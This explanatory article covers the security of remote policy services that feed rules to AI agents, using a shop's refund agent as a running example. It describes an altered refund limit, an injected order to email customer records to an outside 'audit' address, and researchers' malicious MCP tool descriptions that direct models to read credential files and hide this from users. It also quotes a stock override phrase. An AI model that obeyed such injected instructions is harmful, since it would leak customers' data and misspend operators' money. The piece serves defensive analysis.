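# Remote Policy Services as Sources of Instructions for AI Agents, and What Happens When They Are Compromised

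## What a policy service is and why agents rely on one

An AI agent is a language model running in software that lets it call tools and act over several steps. A shop might use one to answer customers, look up their orders, decide whether refunds are due and send the money. To decide well, the agent needs the shop's rules, which the shop often stores outside the agent. A policy service is a remote service from which an agent fetches rules or guidance about how to act. In this example, the agent requests the current refund policy and acts on the document it receives. Anyone who controls the service, or can write to it, therefore has some control over every agent that uses it.

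### How an agent works

A language model takes in text and produces text, so it cannot pay a refund by itself. The software around it, which engineers call the harness, passes text to the model, reads the output and runs any tool the output requests. Liu (2026), in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, defines the harness as the runtime infrastructure that mediates between model output and external action. Liu distinguishes it from the environment (the files, browsers and databases the agent acts on) and from the platform (the product through which people reach the agent). Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) uses the word more narrowly, for the instructions and guardrails the model operates under. Liu's broader sense is more useful for tracing a policy from retrieval to action, because the same software fetches the policy text, passes it to the model and carries out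 the model's next request.

The model chooses each step based on its context, which is all the text it has been given: the operator's instructions, the tool descriptions, the conversation so far and the results of earlier tool calls. The agent runs in a loop in which the model picks a step, the harness runs it and adds the result to the context, and the model picks again. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) points out that, as a result, the same agent may take different paths through the same task on different runs, and the output of an early step becomes input to later ones. For example, a policy that the agent fetches in its second step can still affect a payment it makes in its ninth.

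In an example from Anthropic, an agent is filing a traveller's receipts when the company's system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap. The agent does not know the cap or what other rules might apply, so it asks whether it should pull the expense policy from the company's shared drive. The traveller agrees, and the agent adds what it learns to its plan. A shop handling thousands of refund requests is unlikely to want a person to approve each lookup, so it gives the agent a tool for retrieving policies. A demonstration catalogue from the software project EventCatalog includes a fictional refund agent with a tool that retrieves the current refund policy for a given product category, customer region and reason for escalation. The tool connects through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking agents to outside tools and data.

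The following sections use a similar example throughout. A shop's customer-service agent can read customer records, fetch the refund policy, pay refunds and send email. The policy allows refunds up to $200 without approval. When a customer asks for $900 back on a broken dishwasher, the agent fetches the policy, finds the limit and passes the request to a supervisor.

### Policy text and enforced rules

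The shop can write its $200 limit as policy text or as an enforced rule. Policy text is a rule or guidance in plain language, which the shop expects the model to read and follow. An enforced rule is machine-readable, and ordinary software applies it whatever the model outputs.

AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells a product for the second form. A sample in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore adds quality evaluations and policy controls* permits a call to a refund tool only if the user holds the role of refund agent and the amount is under $200. The check runs at a gateway between the agent and the tool, so a request for $900 fails there regardless of the model's reasoning. AWSInsider's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy Reaches General Availability* (2026) reported that the product has since left preview. AWS's documentation also shows a refund rule with a $500 limit in both forms, as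 an English sentence and in Cedar, an open-source language for permissions.

Kaptein and colleagues describe the difference in terms of probability. Instructing an agent never to email customer data without approval makes it less likely to do so, but doesn't prevent it. Removing the agent's permission to send email makes the action impossible. But such permissions are coarse. An agent allowed to both read a database and send email can leak the database, and checking each action separately cannot distinguish harmless combinations from harmful ones.

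Enforced rules can take history into account too. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, built a monitor that records which messages and tool results may have influenced each proposed action, and checks the action against formal rules before it runs. One of their rules, in a logical language called Datalog, is

Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).

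The monitor blocks action *a* if *a* sends something outside, depends on untrusted input, and depends on sensitive data. Both kinds of dependence carry forward, so an event that depends on a tainted event is also tainted. The monitor does not use the model's assessment of the action.

Text is less predictable. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025), a paper on content moderation, warns that switching from paragraphs to bullet points or changing the punctuation can significantly change a model's output. However, Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* suggests that exact formatting probably matters less as models improve.

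Turning every policy into enforced rules is difficult, partly because someone has to translate the policies into code. *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (2025) proposes compiling policy documents into guard code in advance and running the guards before each action. But *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) observes that existing systems typically leave the translation to a language model whose output nobody validates, which moves the uncertainty to an earlier stage. Many rules also require judgement, so a program that can compare an amount with $200 will struggle to apply "refund the customer if the damage was not their fault".

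*Policy-as-Skill* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) tested the effect of letting fixed rules override a model's decisions on 600 policy questions. The rules changed 401 decisions, turning 181 wrong answers into right ones and 137 right answers into wrong ones. Accuracy rose by 59.3 percentage points on spotting conflicts between policies, where the correct answer was always to refer the case for review, but fell by 23.3 points on classifying risk. The exact figures deserve little weight, because the model was small, the eleven policy documents were short research samples, and the team had studied the same tasks while developing the system. It is still believable that fixed rules improve some kinds of decision and worsen others, which suggests that organisations will keep writing a good part of their policy in prose.

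An enforced rule can also come from a remote service. If an attacker changes the limit in the rule file from 200 to 5,000, the gateway will enforce the new limit just as reliably. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee assumes the policy reflects what the user intended. Enforcement protects the shop against a misled model, but it protects against a compromised service only if that service cannot change the rule.

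### Why organisations fetch policies remotely

The simplest reason to use a policy service is that one update reaches every agent. Otherwise, a shop that extends its return period before Christmas would have to find and edit each copy of the policy, and would probably miss one. When OpenAI launched centrally hosted prompts, its *Enhanced Prompt Management* said that many developers were managing prompts "through copy-paste and vibe checks alone". According to its *Prompt management in Playground*, a hosted prompt's single identifier always points to the latest published text unless the developer specifies a version. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes the same advantage for enforced rules, which a team can set once for all its agents and tools.

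OpenAI is moving away from central delivery of prompts. Its *Migrate from prompt objects* set 30 November 2026 as the shutdown date for hosted prompts and advised developers to move the text into their own application code, where they have more control over review, testing and versions. Hosted prompts are similar to policy services, though not the same, and involve the same tradeoff between updating text instantly and being able to review it before it takes effect.

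Rules also change faster than anyone can retrain a model. OpenAI recommends gpt-oss-safeguard, a model that classifies content using a policy the developer supplies, for situations where the harm is new or evolving and "policies need to adapt quickly". A shop facing a product recall or a new kind of refund fraud has a similar need to change its rules quickly.

The last reason is that a model's context holds a limited number of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Anthropic reports that models recall information less accurately as the context fills up. This is partly because every token can relate to every other, so *n* tokens produce *n*² pairwise relationships, and doubling the text quadruples them. Anthropic describes agents that keep only references, such as file paths and links, and load the text when a task requires it.

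An agent can read far less text if it looks up only the policies it needs. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that serve the customers of an imaginary bank and must look up its products and procedures as they go. The bank's knowledge base holds 698 documents and 194,562 tokens. An average task needs 18.6 documents, or about 5,200 tokens at average document length, which is less than 3% of the total. Looking up a policy can also change what the agent does. In one task, a customer who has lost a wallet asks the agent to freeze a card, but the policy for that card and the customer's transaction history together require the agent to cancel it instead.

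The bank's documents set conditions and also expand what the agent can do, because the agent learns of 51 of its tools only by reading about them there. The documents are a knowledge base in a test environment, and a real policy service might not describe tools. If one does, a person who can edit the text can also direct the agent to new capabilities.

### Encrypted connections, digests and signatures

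An encrypted web connection (HTTPS) partly assures an agent that it has fetched the right policy text. The service presents a certificate in which a recognised authority vouches that a public key belongs to a domain name, then proves that it holds the matching private key. The two sides agree on secret keys and use them to protect everything they exchange. This confirms that the agent's software has reached the domain it asked for and prevents anyone in between from reading the policy or altering it unnoticed. It doesn't verify how the policy got onto the server, so if an attacker edited the file there, the agent will receive the edited version.

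A digest is a short value that software computes from a file. The widely used SHA-256 method produces a 256-bit digest from a file of any length. The same file always gives the same digest, and changing a single digit in the refund limit gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to construct two files that share a SHA-256 digest, so a shop that already holds the digest of the policy it approved can tell whether it has received that exact file. But anyone can compute a digest, and a compromised service could publish a new one beside the altered policy, so the shop has to get the digest by a route the attacker does not control.

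A digital signature ties the file to a private key held by the person who approves the policy, who gives out the matching public key. Signing software uses the private key to compute a signature for the file, and anyone with the public key can check it. A valid signature shows that somebody with the private key signed this file and that it has not changed since. The same public key works for later versions of the policy, so the shop does not need a new digest for each one. The signature does not show whether the policy is sensible or still in force. Last year's refund policy, for example, still has a valid signature. If the private key is stored on the server the attacker has taken over, the attacker can use it to sign any file.

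### Prompt injection and two attacks on the refund policy

All three techniques deal with where a text came from and whether it changed on the way, but not with what a model does with it after it arrives. Prompt injection is text that someone without authority places in a model's input and that the model follows as an instruction. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) gave the first systematic account of its indirect form. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker typed directly to the model, but Greshake and colleagues showed that an attacker could plant instructions where an application was likely to retrieve them, such as in a web page, an email or imported code. They demonstrated attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat, on code-completion tools and on test applications they had built with GPT-4. A small injection could direct the model to fetch a larger one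 from elsewhere. They argued that retrieval blurs the line between data and instructions, which makes processing untrusted text comparable to running untrusted code.

The models in those demonstrations are long out of date, but the problem remains. Anthropic now trains its models to recognise injections, monitors live traffic and hires outside testers to attack its systems, but it still warns that these safeguards together are no guarantee.

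An agent fetches a policy in order to follow it, whereas it can reasonably treat a web page, including any orders hidden in it, as material to read. Telling the model to ignore all instructions in retrieved text would therefore make a policy service useless. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) offers a more workable principle: every action should trace back to an instruction from an authenticated user. When the user delegates trust to outside content, that content can authorise actions within the scope of the delegation. If the user says "follow this recipe", for example, the recipe can authorise an hour in the oven but not a bank transfer.

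Suppose an attacker can change what the shop's policy service delivers, which security people call an upstream compromise. In attack A, the attacker changes only the policy's limit, from $200 to $5,000. The customer with the broken dishwasher gets $900 at once, and no supervisor hears about it. In attack B, the attacker leaves the limit at $200 but adds a paragraph ordering the agent to send customer records to an outside "audit" address. The agent can comply because it can read the records and send email.

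Attack A changes a value that the policy can legitimately set. The shop might really raise the limit to $5,000 during a recall, and its policy would then look just like the attacker's. Attack B calls for an action that no refund policy should be able to require, however official its wording.

Qu and colleagues also propose a test for content that skews an agent's judgement without giving it any orders, and attack A slips past it. Let *q* be the user's request, *d* the outside text and *J* the agent's decision. Then for any inserted material *δ* that does not bear on the correct answer, the decision should stay the same:

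J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d).

This rules out, for example, a paper that wins a better review by praising itself. A refund limit, however, does bear on the answer, so even a perfectly careful reader who had only the altered policy would pay the $900. To catch attack A, the shop must know something from outside the text, either what the limit should be or who set it. The shop can block attack B without such knowledge by never letting a refund policy cause customer records to be sent anywhere. That rule wouldn't block anything the shop wants its refund policies to do.

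## How policy text travels from a remote service to an agent's actions

When the shop's agent declines to pay $900 for a dishwasher, it applies a $200 limit that somebody wrote earlier on another machine. The table follows that limit through the eight steps from writing to refusal and lists who could change the output of each step.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Who could alter it |
|---|---|---|---|
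| Authoring | The shop's decision about refunds | A document with a $200 limit | Anyone with an editor's account |
| Storage | The document | The current version on a server | The server's administrators, the hosting company, anyone with their passwords |
| Delivery | The agent's request | A response containing the policy | Whoever runs the service, or a proxy that decrypts the traffic |
| Parsing | The response | Text or settings that the agent's software can use | The developers of that software |
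| Caching | The parsed policy | A copy for later use | Any person or program that can write to the cache |
| Placement | The policy, the conversation, earlier tool results | The model's context | The harness's developers, and anyone whose text competes for space |
| Decision | The context | A proposed action | The model's developer, and anyone whose text is in the context |
| Tool call | The proposed action | A payment, or a refusal to pay | Whoever runs the harness, the gateway or the payment system |

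An alteration near the top of the table reaches more agents. Someone who edits the stored document changes the rule for every agent that fetches it, while someone who edits a cached copy on one machine usually affects only that machine. People without access to the service can still interfere at the points in the lower rows. For example, a customer who can't edit the refund policy can send messages that appear beside it in the agent's context.

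An enforced rule can still stop the payment at the last step. In the July release of MCP (Model Context Protocol, 2026), each web request to a server has the tool's name in a header, so a gateway can allow or refuse a tool by name without reading the rest of the request. But the refund amount is in the body, so a gateway that enforces the $200 limit has to read that too.

### Four channels into the agent

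Administrator settings usually arrive before the agent starts work. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accepts them from four sources, ranked in this order: a remote server, the operating system's device-management policy, a file in a system directory, and a Windows registry value that the user can edit. Changing the device-management policy takes administrator rights, so Anthropic describes it as resistant to tampering. Most of these settings are enforced rules, such as a list of commands the agent may not run. An administrator can also supply policy text, such as the company's coding standards, in an organisation-wide file called CLAUDE.md. Anthropic says Claude Code loads that file before the user's and the project's instructions.

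Model Context Protocol's *Discovery* (2026) defines an optional `instructions` field for plain-language guidance to the model on how to use an MCP server. Each tool also has a description, and whoever runs the server controls both texts. The server also reports its own name and version, but the protocol does not verify them, and the specification advises clients (the agent's side of the connection) not to rely on them for security decisions. A client can call a tool without first requesting the instructions, so two agents that use the same server may not have read the same guidance.

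The instructions can do more than explain the tools. Anthropic uses the field on its own documentation server to tell the model to "Prefer information returned by this server over prior knowledge". It also points the model to further guidance on the server and asks it to read whatever is relevant. This is harmless on a documentation server, but it shows that a few sentences at the start of a session can lead the model to give more weight to everything the server returns later.

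The model may not receive all of this text. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code loads server instructions when a session starts and by default cuts them off after 4,096 characters. The same limit applies to the descriptions of tools that load at the start, while the limit for tools the model searches for later is 16,384 characters. If a refund policy in the instructions field listed its exceptions after character 5,000, the model would receive the general rule but not the exceptions.

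Some developers have worked around this truncation. According to a comment in lean-ctx's *instructions.rs*, Claude Code cut instructions off at 2,048 characters at the time. Lean-ctx, a software package that includes an MCP server, therefore installs the full text as a rules file on the user's machine. This preserves the text, but a later correction on the server will not reach the agent until something updates the local file.

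Caching creates a similar delay. Under Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026), a server attaches a lifetime in milliseconds to its instructions, tool lists and some other results. The client treats the copy as fresh while

now < t_received + ttlMs,

where *t_received* is the time the response arrived and *ttlMs* is the lifetime. Suppose an attacker controls the shop's MCP server for ten minutes and serves altered tool descriptions with a lifetime of 86,400,000 milliseconds, which is one day. A client that follows the hint can go on using them until the next day, even though the shop has repaired the server. The repaired server can cut this short by notifying clients that its tools have changed, and a client may fetch again early if it suspects a change.

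The server also marks each result as private or public. A shared gateway may store a public result and serve it to any user, so one altered response could reach many agents. The official Python toolkit for building servers defaults to a lifetime of zero and private scope, both cautious values, though Model Context Protocol notes that clients choose whether to honour such hints. These defaults help against careless configuration, but an attacker who controls the server can change both. The specification also lets clients use an expired copy when they try to replace it and fail.

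In the running example, the policy arrives as a tool result. By default, Claude Code accepts up to 25,000 tokens of output from an MCP tool. It saves a longer result to a file and gives the model the file's location, so the model sees the policy only if it opens the file. If a tool returns an error message of more than about 11,000 characters, Claude Code keeps the first and last 5,000 characters and notes how many it removed. If a policy service refused a request and explained its rules in a long error message, Claude Code could cut the middle of the explanation.

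The fourth channel starts with a skill, a folder of instructions that the agent loads for a particular kind of work. A skill for handling refunds might contain the sentence "Before deciding, read the current rules at this address." The agent fetches the page with an ordinary web tool, and the page enters the context as a tool result. A reviewer who approved the skill approved only the sentence and the address. Whoever controls the page can later change the rules without changing the skill. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, used this arrangement in its instruction file. Some skill indexes publish digests of skills, but a skill's digest would still match after the page changed.

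Claude Code can also receive skills directly from MCP servers. Administrators can turn this off, and the restriction applies if any administrator-controlled source sets it.

### Claude Code's server-managed settings

Anthropic's documentation of server-managed settings covers nearly the whole path in detail. Unlike the shop's policy service, this system configures a coding agent and delivers mainly enforced rules. Like any policy service, it must still handle slow networks, malformed documents and outdated copies.

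An Owner of the customer's organisation edits a settings document in a web console. The editor checks the document against a schema, a formal description of the permitted keys and values. It warns about errors but still lets the Owner save, partly because the schema can lag behind new releases. Anthropic's servers store the result, and an audit log records which account and device made the change. Claude Code fetches the settings at startup and checks for updates every hour. Running sessions can therefore receive a new rule within about an hour, including a malicious one from an attacker who has taken over an Owner's account. Some changes, including the choice of model, take effect only at the next launch.

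Claude Code validates the document again when it arrives. According to Anthropic, if one entry is invalid, Claude Code reports the error and applies the remaining valid entries. Dropping a restriction can be dangerous, so some settings fall back to their strictest value. For example, an administrator might allow the agent to reach a set of web domains and forbid a few others. If the forbidden list contains an error, Claude Code withholds the permitted list too until somebody fixes the error. Anthropic chose leniency where strictness could stop everyone's work. For example, Claude Code ignores the minimum version requirement if the version is unreadable.

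This validation checks a permission rule's structure against a schema, so it catches malformed rules but not an attacker's rule that fits the schema.

Claude Code also stores a copy of the settings on the user's machine. At the next launch it applies most of that copy at once and fetches a fresh one in the background. It withholds certain values until the server has confirmed them, including:

- the addresses of network proxies and the certificates that Claude Code should trust;
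- the address to which Claude Code sends its requests;
- passwords and access tokens;
- the list of MCP servers that the organisation provides.

Most of these values could interfere with the confirmation. If Claude Code applied a cached proxy address before confirming it, it would send its request for fresh settings through that proxy. Someone who had tampered with the cache could then intercept the request that would have exposed the tampering. Because Claude Code withholds these values, an edit to the cache lasts only until the next successful fetch.

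On the first launch, Claude Code has no saved copy of the settings to fall back on. If the developer signs in at startup, it waits up to five seconds for the settings. If the developer does not sign in at startup, or the five seconds run out, it opens the session while the fetch continues, so the organisation's remote restrictions do not apply for a short period.

By default, Claude Code keeps working when it cannot fetch the remote settings. If this happens at startup, it warns the user and uses its cached copy, without the withheld values. If the machine has no cached copy, it gives a warning and starts without the remote settings, but still applies any settings that administrators have placed on the device. If an hourly update fails, running sessions continue.

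An administrator can make startup fail closed by turning on `forceRemoteSettingsRefresh`. Claude Code then waits at startup for a fresh copy of the remote settings and exits if it can't get one. It caches this setting along with the others, so the requirement also applies to later launches, and an administrator can cover the first launch by placing the setting on the device. With the setting on, a network fault between the company and Anthropic can stop every developer from starting Claude Code. Anthropic can also impose a milder requirement on some business accounts, which accepts a recent cached copy. For companies that deliver settings through their own gateway, the strict behaviour applies automatically to most startup failures.

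A forced refresh ensures that the settings are current, but if an attacker has changed them in the console, Claude Code will require the attacker's version.

Settings on the device protect against this less than one might expect. By default, Claude Code takes most settings from the highest-ranked source that supplies any, and the remote server ranks first, so a single remote setting can displace most of a policy file that the company installed on its machines. Administrators can choose to combine the sources instead, but when remote settings are present, that choice must also come from the remote source. Some settings are exceptions, such as a ban on a particular MCP server, which Claude Code enforces if any administrator-controlled source contains it. A company that wants a local limit that the remote service cannot change therefore has to check how Claude Code treats each setting.

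### User approval and unattended runs

Claude Code asks the user to approve some remote settings before they take effect, including those that run shell commands, weaken the sandbox that isolates the agent, or redirect its network traffic. It also asks for approval of hooks, which are commands it runs automatically at certain points, such as after it edits a file. If the user rejects the settings, Claude Code exits.

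Delivered instruction text needs no such approval. An administrator can send an organisation-wide CLAUDE.md through the `claudeMd` key. Anthropic explains that approval isn't needed because Claude Code executes hooks but passes this text to the model. Claude Code still checks permissions for any tool the model uses while following the text. Versions before 2.1.260 did ask for approval, so Anthropic deliberately dropped the requirement.

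The distinction makes sense if the permissions are narrow. It is less reassuring for the shop's agent, because attack B's order to email customer records to an outside address is also only text. The agent already has permission to use both tools, so a check on each would stop the attack only if it covered the email's recipient or the data in it.

Approval also works differently when Claude Code runs without an interactive session, for example when another program starts it to complete one task. It can't show the approval dialog, so it applies the settings that would have needed approval, but only for that run. It doesn't record them as approved or save them to the cache, and the next interactive session shows the dialog. If no interactive session takes place, each new run fetches and applies the settings again.

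A malicious hook could therefore run on an unattended machine before anyone had the chance to reject it. The shop's refund agent would also run unattended, so its situation is closer to this one than to that of a developer at a keyboard. Asking for approval is a weak safeguard for a system meant to act without a person present, and refusing all such settings would prevent administrators from configuring it remotely.

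Anthropic describes server-managed settings as "a client-side control, not a security boundary". On a device that the user's company doesn't manage, the user can bypass them without administrator rights. One way is to point Claude Code at a different provider, which makes it skip fetching the settings. For stronger guarantees, Anthropic recommends storing the settings on company-managed devices. Its warning concerns users who want to evade a legitimate policy and doesn't address attackers who have changed the policy at its source.

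### How a trusted policy can disappear inside the agent

A policy that arrives intact can still be missing when the model decides what to do, because long tasks produce more text than the harness can pass to the model, and the harness drops or summarises some of it. *Ghost in the Context* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) studies what this does to policies. It introduces the term "policy-carriage integrity" for the requirement that every applicable trusted policy is present, accurate and attached to the right object immediately before the agent acts.

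Santos-Grueiro writes the agent's action as

a_t = M(E(H_t)),

where *H_t* is the full history so far, *E* is the software that selects and condenses it, and *M* is the model. A policy can be in *H_t* without being in *E(H_t)*, which is all the model sees. It can fail to get through in three ways. In eviction, the software drops it. In semantic weakening, a summary loosens it, so that "refund up to $200 without approval" becomes "refund when appropriate". In misbinding, the words survive but apply to the wrong thing, as when "this order" now points to a different order.

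None of these requires an attacker, though an attacker could make them more likely. A customer who pastes pages of irrelevant text into a refund request might push the policy out of the agent's context window without any prompt injection.

To measure the crowding, Santos-Grueiro first subtracts the fixed parts of the context:

B_effective = W_backend − T_fixed overhead − T_reserved output.

*W_backend* is the model's full capacity in tokens. The fixed overhead includes the system text, the tool definitions and the final request, and the reserved output is room for the model's reply. *B_data* is the budget left for other text after subtracting the overhead, the reserved output and the active policies from *W_backend*. The pressure *ρ* is the amount of other text to be included, divided by *B_data*. Suppose a model accepts 32,000 tokens, with 6,000 of overhead and 2,000 reserved for the reply.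 If the policy takes 1,000, then 23,000 remain, and a history of 46,000 tokens gives *ρ* = 2.

The study applied this measure to recorded runs from two systems. The runs from AutoGen, a framework for building agents, covered 90 customer-service tasks in retail, air travel and telecommunications, and contained 1,672 moments at which the agent was about to act. The runs from OpenHands, a toolkit for coding agents, covered five programming tasks and contained 324 such moments. None came close to overflowing, and the highest pressure was 0.044 for AutoGen and 0.113 for OpenHands.

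Santos-Grueiro then replayed the same histories at artificially higher pressures, placing the policy either in a protected position, such as the system text, or in an early message in the ordinary history. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the policy survived.

| System and method of shortening the history | Position of the policy | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.75 | ρ = 1 | ρ = 2 | ρ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
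| AutoGen, token limit | Protected | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| AutoGen, token limit | Ordinary history | 15% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| AutoGen, keeps start and end | Ordinary history | 43% | 26% | 15% | 1% | 0% |
| AutoGen, message buffer | Ordinary history | 16% | 16% | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| OpenHands, rolling removal | Protected | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| OpenHands, rolling removal | Ordinary history | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
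| OpenHands, summarising | Ordinary history | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The protected policies always survived. Policies in the ordinary history often disappeared, and the AutoGen methods lost many even when the history was short enough to fit. Summarising failed by weakening rules, while the other methods removed them altogether.

A policy that the refund agent fetches in its second step arrives as a tool result, which many harnesses would treat as ordinary history. The study did not test fetched policies, so the percentages may not apply to them. The percentages also don't show how often deployed agents lose policies, because the recorded runs did not come close to the pressures in the table. They are still a reason to check where a harness puts fetched policy text and what the harness removes first.

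Sometimes the policies alone are too long for the space available. Santos-Grueiro separately tested 48 such overload settings, with the software reinserting the exact text of every active policy before calling the model. In 25 of them, the software proceeded with an incomplete set and gave no sign that anything was missing. Allowing some extra space reduced this to 20. Checking beforehand whether the whole set would fit, and stopping if it would not, eliminated all 25. The same check performed badly when the software tried to reinsert every policy, active or not, because it stopped all 48 cases, including 23 in which the active policies alone would have fitted. Santos-Grueiro includes the check in a broader proposed design, but measured no advantage for that design over exact reinsertion with the check.

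Losing a policy matters only if it changes what the agent does, and no such effect appeared in the study's main behavioural test. Five models completed 90 runs in which an unsafe tool was always available, and they never proposed an unsafe action. They finished the task safely in 60 runs, produced malformed output in 21 and refused unnecessarily in 9.

This null result is weaker than it looks, because the policy was missing or damaged in only 20 of the 90 runs. Even if those 20 were independent, zero unsafe proposals would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 14% at 95% confidence. The tool definitions in every run also contained indirect hints about the policy, so a model could have inferred much of it without the full text. A tool description that mentioned supervisor approval might give the refund agent a similar hint.

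A supplementary comparison did find some unsafe actions. In one group of tasks, the agent handled documents it was not supposed to disclose. It made no prohibited disclosures in 24 runs with the policy visible, and 4 in 24 runs with the policy removed. A similar comparison with tasks about access to cloud systems found 0 unsafe actions with the policy and 1 without it. Santos-Grueiro does not treat these results as proof that crowding the context causes unsafe actions, because the comparison also changed the software that assembled the context. The numbers are also small, but they make it plausible that an agent without its policy will sometimes do what the policy forbids, particularly if nothing else in the context suggests the rule. A numerical limit is hard to guess from common sense, so an agent that had lost the shop's refund policy would have little reason to settle on $200.

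## Why the returned text is usually not validated

The model can receive a complete policy that is still the wrong one. Before the model reads it, the agent's software can check where the text came from, whether it has the expected form, whether it contains suspicious phrases, and whether a person has approved the source. None of these checks compares the policy with what the shop decided. The table shows the result of each check for attack A, which raises the refund limit from $200 to $5,000, and attack B, which adds an instruction to email customer records to an outside "audit" address.

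| Check | What a pass establishes | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted connection | The text came from the requested domain, and nobody altered it on the way | Passes | Passes |
| Schema | The reply has the expected fields and types of value | Passes, unless the schema sets a maximum below $5,000 | Passes if the reply has a free-text field |
| Keyword filter | The text contains none of the listed phrases | Passes | Passes, unless its wording matches a listed phrase |
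| One-time approval | A person accepted the tool or text on a particular day | Passes if the attacker strikes later | Passes if the attacker strikes later |

### Encrypted connections

Both attacks pass the first check because the altered policy really does come from the shop's policy service.

A valid certificate also doesn't show that the domain still belongs to the organisation the shop chose. *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026), an article that the security vendor Ox Security contributed to The Hacker News, covers the company's analysis of 15,465 publicly listed MCP servers, which shared 5,095 distinct host names. It reports that 2.3% of the host names no longer led to any address. Six were on expired domains that anyone could register for $4 to $12 a year. Whoever registered one could obtain a valid certificate for it, and an agent still configured to use the old server would connect without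 a warning.

The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (May 2026), a guidance document for organisations adopting the protocol, notes that MCP relies on encrypting the connection and has no built-in way to check that a message is intact. The agency suggests adding signatures and expiry times to the messages. These would protect a policy that passes through a proxy on its way to the agent, but not one altered at the service itself, if the service signs its own messages.

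### Schemas

A schema can check more of the reply. Suppose the policy service returns a currency, a number called `refund_limit` and a string called `guidance`, which holds the rest of the policy in prose. A schema that requires the limit to be a positive number will accept both 200 and 5,000. The shop could add a maximum of $500, which would stop attack A, but it would then rely on a figure it had chosen in advance and kept outside the service. It would also have to change that figure before paying larger refunds in a recall.

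Attack B fits in the `guidance` field. The schema can require that field to contain text and can limit its length, but one extra sentence about an audit address can pass both checks. Removing the field would leave the attacker nowhere to put the order, but the shop would also lose every rule that needs a sentence, such as the one about damage that was not the customer's fault.

Many systems don't reach this tradeoff. According to the NSA, the code that encodes and decodes MCP messages often lacks strict validation because the protocol leaves it to each developer. The agency warns that comments and prompts inside those messages can carry injected instructions. It recommends checking every tool call against a schema, an expected range of values and the data's intended use. A range check would catch attack A, and a check on intended use might catch attack B, but someone who knows the shop's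 refund business has to write both. The guidance gives examples of weak validation but doesn't measure how common it is.

### Keyword filters

A keyword filter looks for phrases common in attacks, such as "ignore previous instructions". But a refund policy, unlike a web page, consists of instructions. The real policy might include "send claims above $200 to a supervisor" and "email the customer a receipt", while attack B includes "email customer records to the audit address". A filter that blocks instructions to send email will also block the real policy, and one that looks only for blatant phrases will miss attack B. Attack A changes only digits, so it adds no phrases for a filter to detect.

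In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) used pattern matching to scan the source code of 14,353 MCP servers, then checked 294 of the findings by hand. Of those, 56% were real problems. Where the pattern itself was the problem, as with dependencies that had no fixed version, 93% of the findings were correct, compared with only 17% for command injection, which depends on how the program later uses a piece of text.

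The hand-checked findings did not include poisoned tool descriptions, so the study gives no accuracy figure for hidden instructions. But policy text seems closer to the harder cases. Whether an order to email records is harmful depends on who owns the address and what the shop intended, and neither is in the text. The scanner's patterns for poisoned descriptions covered orders to override earlier instructions, hide actions from the user or read credential files. Attack B is worded as a routine audit requirement and contains none of these orders.

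Scanners also differ in how many servers they flag. Schipper (2026), in *MCP server security scores are review prompts, not verdicts*, cites a July 2026 study in which existing scanners rated 96.89% of MCP servers as risky, a result the study described as unreliable. Blocking every server they flagged would leave almost none to use. Schipper's own scanner puts 63% of servers in its lowest risk band.

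### What MCP clients checked in practice

In *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested how much checking happens on the agent's side. In November 2025 they connected seven MCP clients (Claude Desktop, Claude Code, Cursor, Cline, Continue, Gemini CLI and Langflow) to a malicious server they had built, and made ordinary requests, such as adding two numbers. The addition tool's description contained instructions for the model to read two files containing credentials, pass their contents to the tool as a "sidenote" and avoid mentioning this to the user. Three other tools had descriptions intended to log the user's activity, create a phishing link, and download and run a script.

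Five of the seven clients accepted the tool descriptions without scanning them, and the other two, Cline and Gemini CLI, had only partial checks. The MCP specification does not require clients to validate this text.

The attacks nevertheless failed more often than they succeeded. Of the 28 combinations of client and attack, Huang and colleagues rated 16 safe, 7 partly safe and 5 unsafe. Cursor accounted for four of the unsafe results and Cline for the other. Claude Desktop did not scan descriptions either, but its model refused to read the credential files. In several clients, the model's judgement stopped attacks that validation might have caught.

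Cline's unsafe result also shows that filtering by domain name is a weak defense. Cline and Cursor both rejected downloads from suspicious domains such as attacker.com, but when told to, they fetched and ran a script from a domain whose name was not obviously suspicious. An attacker using attack B would presumably choose a similarly inconspicuous name.

The clients did not all run the same model, so the comparison can't fully separate a client's safeguards from its model's behaviour. Both the safeguards and the models' behaviour have changed in the year since the tests. The finding about missing validation applies to policy services more readily than the success rates do, because the test attacks were conspicuous. They contained requests for passwords or unfamiliar scripts, and one included an instruction to keep a secret. A $5,000 refund limit lacks these warning signs, so a model that has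 learned to refuse such requests may still accept it.

### What an approval covers

Many clients ask a person to approve a tool before the agent uses it. This is the only one of the four checks in which someone who knows the shop's intentions might read the text. An employee who saw the new policy could spot the $5,000 limit or ask why the auditors needed customer records.

Human approval is a safeguard only if the employee reads what they are approving. Huang and colleagues found that Claude Desktop and Cline showed all of a tool's inputs in their approval windows, but users had to scroll sideways to see long values in full. People who approve many requests also tend to stop reading them. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, calls this consent fatigue and warns that it can significantly undermine human approval.

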